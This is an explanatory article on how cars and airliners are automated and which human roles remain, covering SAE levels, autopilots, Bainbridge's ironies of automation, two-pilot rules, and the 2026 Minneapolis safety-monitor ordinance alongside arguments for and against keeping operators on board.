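# Human operators and attendants in automated vehicles and aircraft: who may still be needed, and what autopilot experience shows

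## How cars and aircraft are automated, and which human jobs remain

Vehicle automation means using sensors, computers and motors to do work that a driver or pilot would otherwise do. It includes cruise control that keeps a gap to the car ahead, autopilots that fly most of an airline journey, and taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Some metro lines have run without drivers since the early 1980s. But every airliner still has two pilots, and the companies that run driverless taxis employ people in control rooms and depots to look after the cars. How many people a vehicle needs, and where they should be, depends largely on what happens when the automation can't handle a situation.

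### The levels of driving automation

Most companies and regulators describe automated cars using a scale from SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 to 5. The scale matters here mainly because it specifies who must act when the system cannot continue.

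Levels 0, 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the system at once, without waiting for a warning. Level 0 has no lasting automation, Level 1 helps with either steering or speed, and Level 2 helps with both. Tesla Autopilot, despite its name, is a Level 2 product.

A car at Level 3 or above has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set limits while engaged. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to what is there. The limits are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the system's makers designed it, which engineers call its "operational design domain". One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that may run only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

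A Level 3 system may still need a driver. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022 for slow motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must still be able to notice an alert and perform a takeover, which means resuming control from the automation. SAE International compares this with a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. After the alert, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. If nobody responds, the car may brake to a stop in its lane, but this is a backup, and the design still relies on the person to take over.

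When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue its trip, its automated system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable state, usually a stop. The vehicle might stop on the road shoulder with its hazard lights on or, after a bad enough failure, in the traffic lane. Nobody on board has to do anything, and SAE classes even a person in the driver's seat as a passenger. Designers may also prevent passengers from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. Level 5 differs only in having no limits on its operating conditions. The driverless taxis now in service all work within such limits, so they are Level 4.

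A car that can pull over by itself when the shoulder is empty, but needs a person when there is no shoulder, is still at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, and a level describes how a feature is designed, regardless of how people use it. A driver who reads a phone while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE document, treats the stated level and operating conditions as a promise from the developer to the public. That seems right, since nobody can tell a car's level just by watching it drive.

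### Autopilots and fly-by-wire

An airliner's autopilot follows a flight path that the pilots have chosen. They set a heading, altitude and speed on a panel, or load a route into a computer, and the autopilot moves the controls to match. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016) groups the autopilot with two related devices, the flight director (which shows pilots on a display where to steer) and automatic thrust control. None of these devices chooses the route, talks to air traffic control or decides whether to fly around a storm.

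An ordinary autopilot is close to Level 2 on SAE's scale, because the pilots fly when it disconnects. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* recommends that airlines stress in their policies that the pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times.

Automatic landing is a partial exception. Wide-body jets of the early 1970s could land themselves in zero visibility. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, their designers used duplicated or triplicated computers so that no single fault would stop the system during the approach. These computers had to work for only several minutes at a time.

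Fly-by-wire is separate from the autopilot. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, following rules called control laws. They do this whether the autopilot is on or off. A Boeing 737 has an autopilot, but cables and hydraulics link the pilot's main controls to the wings and tail. On an Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, a pilot flying by hand moves a sidestick that sends signals to computers.

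A crew that loses the autopilot can therefore still fly the aircraft, while a crew that loses every fly-by-wire channel might have almost no way to control it. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the FAA first proposed in the 1970s that such systems should be as reliable as the wings, meaning that they should never fail. Engineers could not design to that standard, and in May 1974 the agency decided that the predicted probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be about one in a billion per hour of flight.

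### How the cockpit shrank to two

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in 1914, but crews grew for decades afterwards. A long-range airliner of the late 1940s could carry two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Better radios and navigation equipment removed the need for the radio operator and navigator, but the flight engineer stayed longer. Short-haul jets such as the Douglas DC-9 (1965) and the Boeing 737 (1968) flew without one, despite objections from pilots' unions. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two-pilot crews were safe on the new generation of jets, and the Boeing 767 entered service with two pilots the following year. When a two-pilot version of the 747 followed in 1989, flight engineers were being phased out even on the largest aircraft.

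US certification rules still reflect the reasoning behind those changes. The Code of Federal Regulations requires officials who set the minimum crew for an aircraft type to consider the workload, including the extra work in an emergency, and how far the aircraft can isolate its own failures without the crew's help. Where the operating rules call for at least two pilots, officials must also consider what happens if one becomes incapacitated.

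### The jobs that remain

Automation has split the old job of driver or pilot into several. This table gives the names that apply from here on.

| Job | Where the person is | What the person does | Can the person move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot or driver | On board | Flies or drives, or supervises the automation and takes over | Yes |
| Safety monitor | On board | Watches the automated system and can intervene in the driving | Yes |
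| Attendant | On board | Looks after passengers, cargo or equipment | Not in normal service |
| Remote assistant | Elsewhere | Gives information or advice to the vehicle | No, the vehicle keeps control of its own motion |
| Remote driver | Elsewhere | Steers, brakes or accelerates over a data link | Yes, while the link holds |
| Field crew | Depot or roadside | Reach a stopped vehicle and drive or tow it away | Yes, once they arrive |

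News reports tend not to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In SAE's example of remote assistance, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A person sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system that it can proceed, and the system then does the driving. In SAE's example of remote driving, a delivery vehicle has broken down and parked at the side of a campus road, and a person steers it back to its yard by wireless link.

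### One taxi ride and one flight

A robotaxi is a taxi with an automated driving system and no driver. Depot staff charge, clean and check the car before putting it into service. A passenger books through an app and sits in the back while the system drives. If roadworks that are on no map block the street, the car stops, and a remote assistant looks at the scene and supplies a path around the cones. The system follows that path, still braking for anything in the way. A passenger who feels ill can use controls in the cabin. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) describes one design with a button to reach support staff and another to ask the car to pull over. If a sensor fails, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, and a field crew comes to fetch it. The car has no attendant to lift a suitcase or fold a wheelchair.

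Before a two-hour flight from Chicago to Denver, the captain and an airline dispatcher on the ground agree on the route and the fuel. The pilots load the route into the flight computer and check each other's entries. One of them then flies while the other monitors, handles the radio and works the flaps and landing gear on request. The second pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying", but in 2003 the FAA began to favour "pilot monitoring". According to the FAA's ACT ARC, a committee on airline training, the reason was that it is better to describe pilots by what they do. The new name also acknowledged that failures of monitoring kept showing up in accidents.

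The pilot flying taxies and takes off by hand, and usually engages the autopilot within the first few minutes. After that, the pilot mostly gives the aircraft new instructions. If a controller assigns a different altitude, the pilot dials it in. If thunderstorms appear on the weather radar, the crew ask for a detour and turn the heading knob. The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot near the ground and lands by hand, leaving automatic landing for fog. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) calls the pilots' work flightpath management and defines it as planning, carrying out and assuring the control of the aircraft's path and energy, so hand flying is only one part of it. Cabin crew, who are attendants in the sense used here, look after the passengers and would run an evacuation.

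If an airliner's autopilot disconnects in flight, an alarm sounds and the pilot flying takes the controls. The crew may continue or divert, but they cannot quickly stop, as a robotaxi can by pulling over at the kerb.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States. It opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, put the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles across 15 cities in September 2026, up from 700 in early 2025. A month later Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gave a range of 4,000 to 4,500.

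Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also gives a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly doubling the fleet in ten weeks. Ride counts are more reliable than targets because they come from a regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

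Tesla's position is less clear. It launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board as safety monitors. By August 2026 the Austin cars appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced that the service had passed one million miles with no safety monitor in the vehicle, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

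Later that month, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported that 476 Tesla vehicles were on the Texas register of automated vehicles, but that a community tracker had seen only eight carrying passengers in Austin over the previous week. Trackers miss cars, so eight is a minimum, but the register is still a poor measure of how much service Tesla provides.

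Companies still use safety monitors when they enter a new city or try out a new vehicle. Waymo began testing in Minneapolis in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, all with a driver in the front seat. Four members of the city council have proposed requiring a licensed safety monitor there. The software company Nuro, working with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, removed the safety driver from its test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026. GeekRadar reports that the partners' cars in Houston still have safety operators behind the wheel, and that the public launch should come in early 2027.

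National rules differ, though they may converge. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations agency announced the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. They require manufacturers to have testing, audited safety management and continuous monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

Airline rules have changed much less. The Code of Federal Regulations still requires US airlines to use at least two pilots, one of them in command, however much of the flying the autopilot does. eCFR's *Composition of flight crew* also requires a second in command on smaller commercial aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. Manufacturers and regulators have studied proposals for smaller crews, but no airline flies large passenger jets with one pilot.

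There are four main views on where people should be as automation improves. Some would keep a qualified operator on board, ready to take over, because designers cannot foresee every failure. Others would take the operator out of the vehicle, because people who rarely have to act tend to act late or wrongly and cause accidents of their own. A third group would move the operator to a remote centre, where one person can help many vehicles. A fourth would keep an attendant on board to care for passengers, cargo or equipment, but not to drive.

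## The case for keeping a qualified operator on board

Pilots' unions, the Teamsters (a North American union that represents many truck and delivery drivers) and some automation researchers want a qualified person to stay on board, with working controls and the authority to use them. That means two pilots in an airliner and a licensed safety monitor in a robotaxi or driverless truck.

Supporters of keeping a qualified operator on board give four reasons, which campaigners often treat as one. Designers cannot foresee everything, so somebody has to handle what they miss. Somebody must be legally responsible for what the vehicle does. Passengers may trust a vehicle more with a person in it, and drivers need the work. These reasons require somewhat different people. Handling an unforeseen failure takes skill and recent practice, but even an inattentive monitor with a driving licence would have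 a job and might reassure passengers.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of what automation leaves for people to do, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It deals mainly with industrial plants that operators run from a control room, with some examples from cockpits. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to the argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* because society had come to depend so heavily on complex technology.

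Designers who regard operators as unreliable will try to replace them with automation, but designers' own mistakes are a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers often give little thought to supporting the operator in doing them.

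The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Yet takeovers tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

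Knowledge fades in a similar way. People learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. In plants run by hand, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once doesn't have that time and acts on very little information. Engineers call such a person "out of the loop".

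Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the owners installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them.

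These problems get worse as the automation improves. Suppose a truck's automated driving system needs a takeover once a week, which gives the safety monitor about fifty real takeovers a year. If engineers improve the system until it needs only one every two years, the monitor gets far less practice, and each takeover will probably involve something strange that the engineers never thought of. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

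Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or, if that is impractical, having them practice in a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so the training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover such faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

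The paper only partly supports keeping an operator on board. It explains why people remain necessary, but its points about fading skill and attention also count against relying on a bored monitor. Supporters can reply that the operator's job should include regular practice and real work. Airlines already pay for recurrent simulator training, but a taxi company seems less likely to do so for a monitor earning the minimum wage.

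Bainbridge also recommended shutting a process down automatically where this is simple and inexpensive. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that cannot stop, which operators must stabilise instead. A robotaxi can usually stop, so her argument gives more support to keeping pilots than to keeping safety monitors in taxis.

### Mindell on full autonomy

David Mindell, an engineer and historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked on deep-sea robots, thinks full autonomy is the wrong goal. *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) examines aircraft, spacecraft and undersea vehicles. Mindell found that the most useful machines had come to work more closely with people, even though the expense or danger of having people in such places would seem to be a reason to replace them there first.

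The Apollo lunar module's computer could guide the craft all the way to the Moon's surface, but on all six landings the commander took over for the last part of the descent, giving commands through the computer. Neil Armstrong did so on the first landing because the automatic path led towards a crater surrounded by boulders.

Undersea robots followed a similar pattern. The Autonomous Benthic Explorer, built at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, surveyed the seabed without a cable to the surface. Scientists on the ship still decided where it should go and used the results of each dive to plan the next.

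Mindell compared two ways of landing an airliner in fog. The pilots can watch while the autopilot lands the plane, or a pilot can land by hand using a head-up display, which projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot's eyes. Using the display keeps the pilot involved and in practice, which is the sort of remedy Bainbridge's argument calls for.

Mindell argues that designers build their assumptions about the world into any automated machine, and somebody has to notice when those assumptions are wrong. On this view, engineers should aim for machines that let people choose how much help they want and see clearly what the automation is doing.

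These cases are better evidence for keeping people involved than for keeping them on board. The scientists directing the seabed robot worked from a ship. Mindell was also sceptical about cars with no role for a driver, but the scale of Waymo's driverless service is strong evidence against his doubts. Waymo still depends on remote assistants and field crews, which fits the broader argument that people need to stay involved.

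### Two people in the cockpit

Pilots' unions argue more specifically for keeping the second pilot, and they oppose two proposals. Extended minimum crew operations would leave one pilot alone at the controls in cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot fly a large airliner for the whole flight.

The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents airline pilots in the United States and Canada, argues in *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019) that two pilots catch each other's mistakes. If one dials in the wrong altitude, the other can spot it before the aircraft starts to climb or descend. In an emergency, one can fly while the other works through the checklist and talks to controllers, and if one falls ill, the other can land. The union doubts that a pilot on the ground could replace the second pilot, because data links can fail or be attacked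 and someone on the ground misses much of what is happening in the cockpit.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions across Europe, uses the slogan "one means none", meaning that if the only pilot at the controls falls asleep or collapses, nobody is flying the aircraft.

Going from two pilots to one is a bigger step than removing the flight engineer in at least one respect, because it leaves no second pilot to check each action or take over. Unions, which have jobs to protect, opposed both changes, and airliner accident rates kept falling after the flight engineer was removed.

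### Who answers for the vehicle

US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other rules as far as necessary. A practical argument for giving the pilot this authority is that he or she can see what is happening and shares the danger with the passengers.

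A Level 4 car has no driver to hold responsible, but legislators can shift that responsibility to the company. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

Having a person on board can also put the blame on the wrong party. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety monitor but not the company. The monitor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest the controls takes the blame for a system they had little control over. On the roads, at least, legal responsibility seems a weak reason to keep someone in the vehicle.

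### Public trust

Bainbridge expected people to stay involved in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Surveys find a lot of unease about driverless cars. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from Pew's standing panel, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Most answered online and some by telephone, and the margin of error was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026).

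Pew asked, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" The answers were:

| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely comfortable | 3% |
| Very comfortable | 4% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 16% |
| Not too comfortable | 28% |
| Not at all comfortable | 43% |
| Not sure | 5% |

The two least comfortable groups in Pew's survey add up to 71%. Rogelberg described them as "at least somewhat uncomfortable", but that wasn't one of the survey's answer options, and Pew's wording, "not too comfortable", is a little milder.

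Only 5% of the adults, about 250 people, had ever ridden in a driverless car. In this small group, 40% chose one of the top two comfort ratings, while only 5% of people who had never taken such a ride did. Riding in one may well reassure people, but those who dislike the idea are also less likely to try it.

Attitudes toward driverless cars may be softening. In September 2025, 25% of US adult citizens surveyed by the polling company YouGov were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the cars' development (*Driverless Cars*, 2025). By May 2026, the figure was 32% (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Each poll questioned a little over 1,100 people, so the rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

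The surveys show a lack of trust, but they don't show whether an operator on board would fix it, because none of the questions covered that. Some of the 71% might happily ride with a trained person at the wheel, while others might distrust the software however many people were watching it.

People worry about more than their own safety. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed answers that 4,631 members of the same Pew panel gave in late 2021. More than 60% said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, according to HealthDay (2026). Most feared job losses, and many thought the technology could worsen income inequality. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) also reported low confidence in the cars' ability to get around cities. These answers are old, and few respondents could have seen a driverless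 taxi when they gave them.

### Jobs and the Minneapolis ordinance

Minneapolis came close to requiring an operator on board autonomous cars in 2026. Minnesota had no state law on these cars, and legislators failed to agree on one that spring. A bill to study the vehicles' safety failed on a tied committee vote on 24 March, according to KAXE (2026). Another bill would have stopped cities from making their own rules, and the City of Minneapolis wrote to a House committee to oppose that provision. MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives* reported that Waymo had listed Minneapolis among 21 cities that were "up next".

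Council members proposed an ordinance, "Workers Drive Minneapolis", that would have required a safety monitor in each autonomous rideshare vehicle. The monitor would have needed a driver's licence and "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration", and would have earned at least the minimum wage. The rules would have taken effect in October 2027 and covered Waymo, Tesla's Cybercabs and Amazon's Zoox, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026).

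Supporters of the rule were mainly concerned about jobs. MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026) reported their argument that thousands of rideshare drivers could lose their work without it. Council member Robin Wonsley said that automation had a track record of displacing workers. Supporters also raised safety concerns, such as Waymo cars blocking streets in San Francisco during a power cut in 2025, and wanted to use the year before the rules took effect to study the vehicles.

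Adam Lane, who manages state and local policy for Waymo, called the proposal a "de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". Mayor Jacob Frey's spokesperson called it "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to override the city. It was also unclear whether the city had the legal power to regulate the cars.

A committee of the whole council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 on 29 September, with two members absent, and the council approved it on 1 October. The next day, Frey said on local television that he was vetoing it because requiring a driver in a driverless car didn't make sense (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*).

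The Minneapolis City Council needed nine votes to override the mayor's veto of its driverless vehicle ordinance. The attempt failed 7 to 5 on 15 October, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Wonsley promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The same week, the council in neighbouring St. Paul told its planning commission to study autonomous vehicles and suggest safeguards.

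"De facto ban" seems a fair description of the commercial effect. Waymo could have kept testing in the city with people at the wheel, but a taxi that needs both a paid monitor and expensive sensors has little chance of competing with an ordinary taxi. Requiring only an ordinary driving licence also fits the jobs argument better than the safety one. It would let rideshare drivers move into the new posts, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that coping with rare failures takes much more training.

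### Boston, the states and driverless trucks

Boston had a similar proposal a year earlier, although Rogelberg reported that no other US city had proposed or passed such a measure. City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432* records that councillors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy sponsored an ordinance on commercial autonomous vehicles, which went to committee on 6 August 2025. Minneapolis's council may still be the first in the US to approve such a rule.

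Boston's proposal went further in some ways. The city would first study the effects on employment, and no self-driving cars could operate until the study was finished. An advisory committee with seats for several unions would then recommend whether to allow them, according to Reason (2025). Permitted cars would still need a human safety operator on board who could intervene. A Waymo spokesman said Boston would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes". At the end of October 2025, the councillor leading the review said the text needed more work before a vote, Claims Journal (2025) reported.

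As in Minneapolis, supporters cited both safety and jobs. The Teamsters (2025) called driverless vehicles a threat to public safety and livelihoods. At a rally before the council's first hearing on the subject, an official of the union's Boston branch spoke of jobs "under attack by Waymo", according to GBH (2025).

Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, a 2025 commentary that opposes such rules, describes similar bills in California, Colorado, Washington and Massachusetts.

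| Place and year | Vehicles that would need a person on board | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 and 2024 | Self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Legislature passed both bills; governor vetoed both |
| Colorado, 2025 | Large driverless trucks | Governor vetoed the bill |
| Washington, 2025 | All autonomous vehicles | Bill stayed in committee |
| Massachusetts, 2025 (S.2393) | All self-driving vehicles | Pending in August 2025 |
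| Massachusetts, 2025 (H.3634) | Self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Pending in August 2025 |
| Boston, 2025 | Commercial autonomous vehicles | In committee in October 2025 |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | Autonomous rideshare vehicles | Council approved it; mayor vetoed it; override failed |

The Teamsters backed the bills in California and Colorado. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the 2023 bill unnecessary because state regulators already had the authority to oversee heavy driverless vehicles. On 5 August 2026, Teamsters California filed a lawsuit that R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) presents as an attempt to block the technology.

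Unions have had more success in Massachusetts. The governor's office had planned to legalise driverless rideshare services in an economic development bill, but it dropped the provision in spring 2026 after objections from labour leaders, including those of a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.

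People who agree that a vehicle needs an operator may still disagree about where that person should sit. Texas let Tesla put its safety monitors in the front passenger seat in 2025, while California wanted them behind the wheel. *H. F. No. 4216* (Sencer-Mura, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a bill in the Minnesota House, defined a human safety operator as a licensed person in the driver's seat. A Minnesota House summary describes a permit that would require an operator whenever a commercial vehicle carried passengers or goods. The operator would have to be able to drive the vehicle manually or shut it off, and a monitor in the passenger seat might only be able to shut it off.

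Another Minnesota bill, from Senator Scott Dibble, would have made the requirement temporary. According to Our Streets (2026), a local advocacy group, a company could have removed the human driver once an independent tester had verified that its system worked safely in snow, ice and poor visibility. Until then, the operator would have served as a safeguard in untested conditions. The bill dealt with jobs separately, through a fee on each vehicle to fund programmes for displaced workers.

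## The case for removing the operator

People who want the operator out of the vehicle doubt that a person on board is much of a safeguard. They accept cars that a person drives the whole way and cars that never need a driver, but they object to cars that do nearly all the driving and need a person ready to take over within seconds. Bainbridge explained why that person is likely to be bored, out of practice and unaware of what the system is doing. The operator can also cause a crash by touching the controls while the automation is working well.

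This objection gets stronger as automation improves. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated driving system would crash once every 100,000 miles on its own, and an alert safety monitor prevents nine in ten of those crashes, or nine every million miles. Engineers then improve the system until it would crash only once every 10 million miles, and the monitor, who now has almost nothing to do, prevents only half of those crashes, or one every 20 million miles. If monitors also cause one crash every 10 million miles, the car is now safer without them. Before the improvement, though, removing the monitor would have been reckless.

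Human monitors sometimes cause crashes. In June 2018 the only person in a Waymo test minivan seemed to doze off after about an hour on the road, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*. He touched the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving software, and slept through the warning sounds, and the minivan hit the motorway median.

### Google's highway test

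Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how the company's staff came to favor removing the operator after a test on colleagues at Google, where Waymo began as a project. In autumn 2012 Google lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for their commutes. They drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into one lane and turned the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that cameras were filming them.

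In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson, then the project's leader, said that the 100 employees had two hours of training and loved the system. A Porsche driver who first called the idea stupid ended up wanting everyone to have it, because "people are terrible drivers". But the cameras also recorded a man travelling at 65 miles per hour who turned round to dig a laptop out of his bag, then went back for the cable to charge his phone. Urmson concluded that the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver becomes.

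John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, described a worse case in 2019. An employee fell asleep at about 55 miles per hour, and Google then shut down the highway project, according to Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*. Krafcik had earlier called the test videos "pretty scary" and said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness" (Lincoln Daily News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*).

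These accounts disagree about the year, 2012 or 2013, and about which incident mattered most. They also come from people with a driverless car to promote, and neither Urmson nor Waymo said how many employees stopped paying attention. But the explanation dates back to at least 2014, when Associated Press' *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* reported that employees had relaxed too much to be ready in an emergency. Later experiments on inattention are better evidence of how common the problem is.

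Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that needed no human intervention. It also wanted to help people who cannot drive. Urmson gave the example of a blind man whose journey to work took two hours instead of 30 minutes.

### What Google built instead

In May 2014 Google announced a small prototype self-driving car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. According to Google's *Just press go*, it would have two seats, buttons to start and stop, a screen showing the route and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Google planned to build about a hundred, but its safety drivers would first test versions with manual controls.

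Google left out the controls partly for safety. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that passengers with a wheel or a brake might try to override the system's decisions. California's motor vehicle department, by contrast, published draft rules in December 2015 that would have required a steering wheel and a human driver ready to take control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016).

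NHTSA (2016) told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" under federal vehicle standards, and that no standard expressly required a steering wheel. It did not endorse the claim that controls would be dangerous. The braking standard still required a foot control, and NHTSA said that Google would need a rule change or an exemption to omit it. Waymo later ran its taxi service with cars that kept the wheel and pedals, which its staff can use when nobody is riding.

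Urmson also argued that companies could not reach driverless cars by gradually improving driver assistance. An assistance system has to act only when the driver makes a serious mistake, which he put at about once every 100,000 miles. A self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile, 100 million times as many as an assistance system. Tesla took the gradual route and had driven a million miles without a safety monitor by September 2026. This suggests that Urmson was too pessimistic, although Waymo has driven more than 200 times as far.

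Ford and Volvo also planned to skip the middle stage, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins told the magazine that nobody would buy a partly automated car in order to monitor it. He said people already ate and used their phones at the wheel, and would buy the car to do more of that. In aviation, *Why Direct to Autonomy*, from the Airbus innovation centre Acubed, used the 2018 Uber death to make a similar case. The car industry as a whole did not follow, and carmakers now widely sell Level 2 systems, which depend on the kind of supervision that Google gave up on.

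### Where the 94% and 80% come from

Advocates of driverless vehicles often argue that people cause about 90% of road crashes and 80% of aircraft accidents, so taking people away from the controls should prevent most of these accidents.

The road figure has two likely origins, according to Visual Expert, a website on human error. One is a 1979 study in which researchers found that driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents. The better-known one is NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, and NHTSA weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", which was the driver in 94% of cases (plus or minus 2.2 points), the vehicle in 2%, the environment in 2% and unknown in 2%.

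NHTSA defined the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, "often the last failure in the causal chain". It warned against reading this as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Suppose a driver with worn brakes comes over a hill a little too fast on a wet road and hits a lorry hidden behind a hedge. An investigator might well assign the critical reason to the driver, although trimming the hedge, resurfacing the road or replacing the brakes might also have prevented the crash.

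An automated system also has to do the driver's work, and can do it badly. Failures to notice something, including distraction, made up 41% of the driver-related reasons in NHTSA's survey, and sleep and similar failures another 7%. A machine that never gets tired seems likely to avoid many of these failures. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions, and software has to make the same judgements. It may also make mistakes that people rarely make. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

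NHTSA once used the 94% figure on its website to promote automated vehicles. It removed the figure in January 2022, partly under pressure from Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, according to The Air Current's *What a safety debate about self-driving cars means for self-flying aircraft* (2022).

The aircraft figure is harder to establish. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an electric air taxi with no pilot on board, has attributed it to Boeing. In a 2021 white paper, Wisk wrote that human error accounts for about 80% of airplane accidents, whereas mechanical failure accounted for 80% in the earliest days of flight. But Wisk's *Autonomy is the Path to Everyday Aviation* applies the 80% to general aviation, which covers mostly private and small aircraft and has a much worse safety record than the airlines.

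The Flight Safety Foundation reported in the early 1990s that investigators attributed 70% to 77% of accidents that destroyed a jet airliner to the flight crew. It warned that naming a single primary cause hides other contributors, such as maintenance. "Human error" also includes mistakes by mechanics, who would still service an aircraft with no pilot.

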